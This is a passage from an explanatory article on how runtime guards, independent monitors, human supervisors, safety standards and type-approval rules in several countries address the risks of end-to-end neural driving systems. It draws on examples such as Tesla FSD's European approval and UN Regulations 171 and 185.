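The neuro-symbolic guard from August 2026 adds rules like these to a trained network, TransFuser v6, without changing its weights. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues wrote five rules for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the car's speed. Each sets a limit on the throttle and brake or on the steering, and the guard changes the network's command only as far as the limits require.

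For a red light, the guard first calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

With 20 metres left and a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, the safe speed is 12.65 metres per second. A car travelling at 15 metres per second is 2.35 metres per second too fast. The guard divides this excess by a fixed scaling speed, say 5 metres per second, to get a braking command of −0.47 on a scale from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). This command replaces the network's output if the network called for light acceleration, but changes nothing if the network was already braking at −0.8.

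The team compared the network with and without the guard on Fail2Drive, the simulator benchmark that pairs familiar routes with unfamiliar versions.

| Routes | Measure | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Completed without an offence | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Familiar | Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Unfamiliar | Completed without an offence | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Unfamiliar | Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |

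Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. But the car also drove more slowly, so the share of routes with an offence for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more trips ran out of time. The share of routes completed without an offence evidently doesn't count slow driving, which helps explain why it improved so much more than the driving score. The figures for the network alone came from a public leaderboard rather than the team's own runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

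The guard cannot plan a new route. When the network steered into the oncoming lane in one test, no permitted command remained, so the guard stopped the car. Stopping is better than a head-on collision, but it is not always safe. In 2025, other vehicles hit two Teslas that had stopped in motorway lanes. This risk partly supports Wayve's worry about fixed rules in unusual situations.

DriveSafer, from May 2026, does look for another path. Sural and Rajkumar took the DiffusionDrive planner's first choice of path and made variants with slightly different directions, speeds and sideways positions. They added the planner's second and third choices, scored all the paths for safety and used the safest. A small change can be enough because a car at motorway speed covers about 100 metres in the four seconds planned, so a slight turn at the start moves the end of the path by a metre.

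This check, combined with extra safety penalties in training, cut catastrophic failures on the NAVSIM benchmark by 48%. Road departures fell from 448 to 154. But the score for avoiding at-fault collisions barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3, and 2.8% of scenes still ended in a catastrophic failure. The check cannot help when all the candidate paths are bad. Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined result, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the check and how much from the new training.

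### What if the check misses the same thing?

A monitor is most useful when it can detect hazards that the network misses. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 cases and the monitor misses one in 100. If the monitor has its own sensors and its failures are independent of the network's, both miss the obstacle once in a million cases. If they share a camera, and half of the network's misses happen because the obstacle does not show up in the image, both miss it at least once in 20,000 cases, so the monitor catches at most half of the network's misses.

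DriveSafer is vulnerable to this problem because it scores paths using the planner's own predictions of where other road users will go. It also needs a map and the car's position on it, accurate to less than a lane's width. The August guard's red-light rule relies on the network's outputs, so if the network misses a red light, the guard probably will too.

The guard also uses radar directly to detect obstacles, and brakes for any solid object on the planned path even if the network cannot identify it. In one test, this stopped the car from driving into a wall with a road painted on it. But the network supplies the planned path. When that path bends around an obstacle, the guard searches a narrower strip and lets the manoeuvre go ahead, so a badly planned swerve could weaken the check.

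Waymo's check may not be fully independent of the driving model either. Waymo calls it independent, but also describes it as AI-based, and wrote in 2025 that the driving model's own outputs, such as recognised objects, support the safety validation. Lidar and radar make it less likely that one bad camera image will mislead both the model and the check. But if the model fails to recognise an object, the check may have no record of it. Tesla's visibility warnings, which also depended on the cameras, failed in a similar way.

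Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two separate systems, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar, that each build a full model of the surroundings. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains that if each system fails with probability p and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability p².

Two systems may still disagree about something that has no yes-or-no answer, such as where the lane is. To handle this, Mobileye uses a "primary" system that proposes a path, a "guardian" that judges whether the path is valid, and a "fallback" that supplies another path if it is not. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail, so if the failures are independent, it is as reliable as a majority vote.

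Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that the failures are independent enough. In an article carried by MacSurfer, he said that someone would have to demonstrate in practice that lidar and radar fail independently. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst quoted in the same article, warned that combining two sensor systems can introduce new errors. Partly independent checks are still worth having. If the fallback fails in one in ten of the cases where the primary does, the system still avoids most of the primary's failures, provided the guardian catches them.

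### The driver as a safety check

In a supervised car, the driver is the last safety check. Drivers can see and hear the road for themselves, so a fault in the camera or the network doesn't necessarily keep them from noticing a hazard. But they tend to pay less attention as the network improves.

Watching the road may not be enough to prevent a crash either. In the 2018 paper *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, until an object appeared in its path that the car would not avoid. Twenty-one of them crashed even though they were looking at the object. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor clear instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. Many of the drivers had apparently come to expect the car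 to avoid the object on its own.

Drivers also need time to take over. In Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. A car at that speed travels roughly 60 to 800 metres in that time. Drivers respond faster when the danger is obvious, but in the simulated attacks on openpilot, the car left its lane before a typical driver could have reacted.

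A driver is a poor safeguard against a sudden swerve, which an automatic guard could limit within a fraction of a second. Drivers are more useful when a problem develops slowly and calls for judgement. For example, if a police officer is directing traffic through a red light, a guard with a fixed red-light rule would keep the car waiting.

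## What must a maker show before such a system is allowed on the road?

In many countries, an authority must accept the maker's evidence of safety before a car goes on sale. Engineers prepare that evidence using four main standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The example of a car steering out of its lane when the sun is low shows how the standards cover different sources of danger. In simulations by Ghalan and colleagues, both networks trained only in clear conditions made this error.

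### Four standards, one hazard

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. They then set requirements for particular parts. Unwanted steering often receives the strictest grade, for which the target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. A maker would show what the car does if the camera freezes, the computer corrupts a number or the steering motor jams while the sun is low.

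None of this covers a network that runs exactly as built and still steers badly. The method also depends on listing the ways each part can fail, but DAVE-2's 250,000 weights don't have separate functions whose failures could be listed. Ghalan and colleagues argue that the best-performing end-to-end networks are the hardest to analyze this way.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as glare from low sun. The maker looks for conditions that trigger bad behaviour, tests the system in them, and estimates the remaining risk from conditions nobody has thought of. To test for glare, the maker might drive the same road with the sun at many heights and directions, on wet and dry surfaces, and with a dirty windscreen.

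Engineers can work out many of the conditions that trigger failures in a lane detector from its design, since anything that hides the lane paint could be one. An end-to-end network may steer by fences or shadows, so finding its triggers takes more guesswork. On Ghalan's simulated arterial road, low sun disturbed the network more than fog or night did, because the surrounding terrain cast the whole road into shadow. A tester who considered only glare could have missed this effect.

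Under ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, the maker sets safety requirements for an AI component and shows that the training and test data cover the conditions it will meet. For low sun, useful evidence would include the number of low-sun images from each type of road, proof that the test images came from different drives than the training images, and the steering error at each sun height. Engineers can give a lane detector a precise requirement, such as locating a line to within 10 centimetres at 30 metres. But when the component does all the steering, the requirement is hardly narrower than "keep the car in its lane", and engineers can learn little from a failure about which data were missing.

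UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, covers the whole safety case, which is the argument a maker has to give that its vehicle is safe enough. An independent assessor examines the argument, and the maker keeps checking it against what happens on the road. The standard sets no pass mark for driving. It suits an end-to-end network better because the argument need not follow a list of modules, but the maker must still explain why a limited number of tests is enough.

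### What a safety case contains

A safety case links a claim to evidence through an argument. The law firm Sidley, in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes it as a structured, evidence-based justification for putting a vehicle on the market. A small one for the arterial network that Ghalan and colleagues trained in all four conditions might look like this:

- Claim: at 20 mph on this road, the car stays in its lane in low sun.
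- Argument: the car has 67 centimetres to spare on each side, and an average steering error below a calculated tolerance will not use up that space.
- Evidence: the car completed three simulated laps without leaving its lane, and formal verification put the average error within the tolerance at every strength of low sun.

An assessor would then look for gaps in the evidence. On its laps, the car strayed up to 67 centimetres from the lane centre, which used nearly all the available space. A different program drove the car through the road's two intersections, which the team left out of every measurement. The evidence also came from a simulator, so it does not show how the system would perform with a real camera behind a scratched windscreen.

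The maker could respond by narrowing the claim, for example to exclude intersections, or by adding drives on real roads at dawn. It could also add a monitor that slows the car when the image becomes too poor. The maker would then need to show that the monitor works, since Tesla's visibility warnings failed in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

An outside assessor would need access to the network's weights to repeat the formal verification. Companies guard these closely, so outsiders may find the evidence hard to check.

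### Evidence when there are no modules

The maker of a modular car can report how often the detector misses a lane line and, separately, how the planner behaves when the detector is right. With a single network, most of the evidence is about the driving itself. Tesla's case for European approval is a detailed public example. It relies on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that does not fit existing rules if the maker shows it is at least as safe.

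In Tesla's *Article 39*, the company describes FSD as a network that learns by imitating good human driving, and says this makes it incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla sought five exemptions. They would let the car start manoeuvres by itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, for example, and sometimes exceed the speed limit it has detected. The evidence includes:

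- North American fleet data, in which Teslas on FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road
- 793,000 miles driven by Tesla's engineering fleet in eight European countries, with no collisions that Tesla attributed to FSD
- more than 230,000 tests at features such as traffic lights and roundabouts in six European cities, with a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events

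The fleet comparison is fairer than Tesla's public claim that FSD is seven times safer than the average driver, because it compares Teslas with other Teslas on the same types of road. It is still poor evidence about low sun. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for lighting, weather or traffic. If drivers tend to switch FSD off when the sun dazzles them, the comparison will count crashes in low sun as manual-driving crashes.

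The city tests separate results by weather and time of day. But about 77 of the 6,974 roundabout tests (1.1%) did not pass, and an assessor would want to know what the car did in each failed test. A person also supervised the engineering miles, as with all FSD miles. Tesla argues that judging FSD only by how it carries out manoeuvres would misrepresent a design that relies partly on the driver.

A maker can test the network more directly by replaying one scene with only the sun's position changed. It can also test separate components, such as a guard or a driver-monitoring camera, in the conventional way. Putting a guard around an end-to-end network therefore has a practical advantage, because it gives the maker at least one part with a clear specification.

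### What happens after retraining

If the maker retrains an end-to-end network with added images of low sun, the training can change weights that also affect steering in fog, so the maker has to repeat the fog tests too. In a modular car, much of the evidence about the brakes still holds after the maker improves the lane detector.

Parts of the safety case still hold after the network is retrained. The lane is still 3.5 metres wide, the list of hazards still applies, and so do most of the guard's test results if the guard is unchanged. But the laps and the proof apply only to the old weights, even if the new ones were trained the same way. Sixteen further arterial networks trained with the same method failed Ghalan's stricter driving test.

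UN experts take a similar view. A working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, states that regulated safety systems do not learn while they are in use. Retraining creates a new version, which needs new validation, a new assessment and a controlled software update.

In Europe, an authority tests each update before release and can refuse it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. In the United States, no authority approves driver-assistance software in advance.

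### The rules in late 2026

| Rules | When the authority decides | What they require about the design |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, for driver assistance | Before sale | Documents on inputs, architecture and hazards |
| UN rules for automated driving | Before sale in countries that use type approval, once in force | A safety case and audited safety management |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Before the car may drive itself | No particular kind of software |
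| US federal rules | Mostly after sale | Nothing specific to driving networks |
| China's rules | Before sale | Mainly tests of behaviour and control of updates |

**Driver assistance under UN rules.** The EU applies UN Regulation 171 to Level 2 systems. The original text, *UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2024), is meant to be neutral about technology, but it requires the authority to assess a system's design because driving tests alone cannot verify some requirements.

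The maker must list every input and explain "how each variable affects system behaviour". It must also outline the software architecture and show how it arrived at the system's logic. Explaining the effect of each input is easy for a cruise controller that receives the distance to the car ahead, but for a network that receives millions of pixel values, a true answer would be that each value affects the steering through a great many weights at once. The regulation does not require the maker to explain individual decisions.

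Another requirement suits end-to-end networks better. The maker must analyse situations, such as low sun, in which a system could misinterpret its surroundings even without a fault. The authority can inspect this analysis and order its own tests.

After approval, the maker must report any crash that causes an injury or sets off an airbag if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. It must also report, at least once a year, how far its cars have driven with the system active, a figure that NHTSA does not routinely collect.

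An amended version of UN Regulation No. 171 has applied since 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). Tesla sought its exemptions from this version. In April 2026, UN experts were considering a further change to clarify how to test the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Norway's representative had warned that another planned revision might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

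The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after 18 months of assessment. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD and compared FSD test cars with the newest Teslas without it.

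RDW says the US and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, Tesla's North American collision figures, its largest body of evidence, are weak evidence that the European version is safe, and US crashes are weaker evidence against it.

In April, RDW called FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in June it called FSD only "at least as safe". Both times it credited strict monitoring of the driver, which is not evidence that the network drives better.

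By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres on FSD without any "relevant incidents", a term RDW did not define. Even at the average US death rate, human drivers would cause only about 0.15 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence of safety. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

RDW also sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, Popa reported, so outsiders cannot tell what RDW learned about the network. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objects to this lack of evidence. It writes in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance features EU law already requires.

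The Dutch approval is provisional, and nearly a dozen other countries have followed it. Approval across the EU requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Two meetings have ended without a vote, and the next is on 15 December 2026, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

Much of the dispute concerns speeding and the driver's attention rather than the network's structure. TechCentral.ie reports that Sweden's transport administration opposed a setting that let drivers tell the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Tesla agreed with Germany to cap the excess at 10%, and has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Germany now supports EU approval, while France refuses to authorise the system as it stands. If the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval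 will lapse after six months and countries will have to withdraw the approvals they based on it.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for cars that handle all the driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that makers must have an audited safety management system, record safety data in the car and monitor its performance after sale. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

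Under the treaty process, the rules will take longer to come into force than the month or so UN News expected. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the draft regulation for type approval, numbered 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. A companion regulation covers countries outside that treaty, including the United States and China, but each must still turn it into national law.

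The rules do not prohibit end-to-end networks. UN experts are drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles that covers such networks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft lists risks in areas such as training, data and validation, which could help assessors ask more specific questions about the design.

In Britain, a car may not legally drive itself until the government authorises it under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The car must be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and the Act's safety principles must be written with the aim of making such cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes responsibility for how the car drives, and government inspectors can investigate incidents. The Act does not prescribe how the software works. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into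 force in the second half of 2027. Supervised systems such as FSD fall under the rules for driver assistance.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars to federal safety standards, none of which includes a driving test for a steering network. NHTSA relies on crash reports, defect investigations and recalls, although some states, such as California, require permits for driverless cars. NHTSA's current rule-making on automated cars covers other matters, including October 2026 proposals to remove unnecessary requirements for manual light controls and to set a standard for optional cyan lamps that identify automated cars, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

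Regulators can still examine a design in detail during an investigation, as NHTSA's questions about FSD in poor visibility show, but the public learns much less. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's web page, nearly all of which were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

In China, the industry ministry must approve a model before sale. A February 2025 notice requires makers to file software updates with the authorities before releasing them. A draft standard for driver assistance, published in September 2025, included track tests, road tests and driver monitoring. In December 2025 the ministry approved its first two Level 3 cars, each restricted to certain roads and speeds. These measures mainly concern how the car behaves, not what kind of network it uses.

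### Outcomes or insight into the design?

One argument for judging only outcomes is that we already test human drivers this way. An examiner watches a learner drive and does not need to know how the learner's brain works. A rule requiring a separate lane detector might also keep a safer design off the road, and a rule requiring written reasons might produce convincing text whose meaning, as with Orion, had little effect on the driving.

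A driving examiner already knows that people who drive well at noon can usually keep to the lane when the road falls into shadow, so the examiner need not test it. Ghalan's arterial-road network, which was trained in clear conditions, could not keep to the lane in shadow. An authority that knows only how a network drove on the test day has little basis for predicting how it will drive in other light.

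Deaths are too rare for a maker to measure a car's death rate before it goes on sale. Collecting better statistics after that involves the public in the test.

The case for requiring makers to give some insight into how the system works is therefore stronger, as long as authorities ask questions engineers can answer. A maker can say how much of its training data was recorded in low sun, whether the visibility warning depends on the same camera as the steering, and what the car does when glare blinds that camera. European authorities can ask such questions before approving a car, whereas NHTSA sent Tesla its detailed list after nine crashes.
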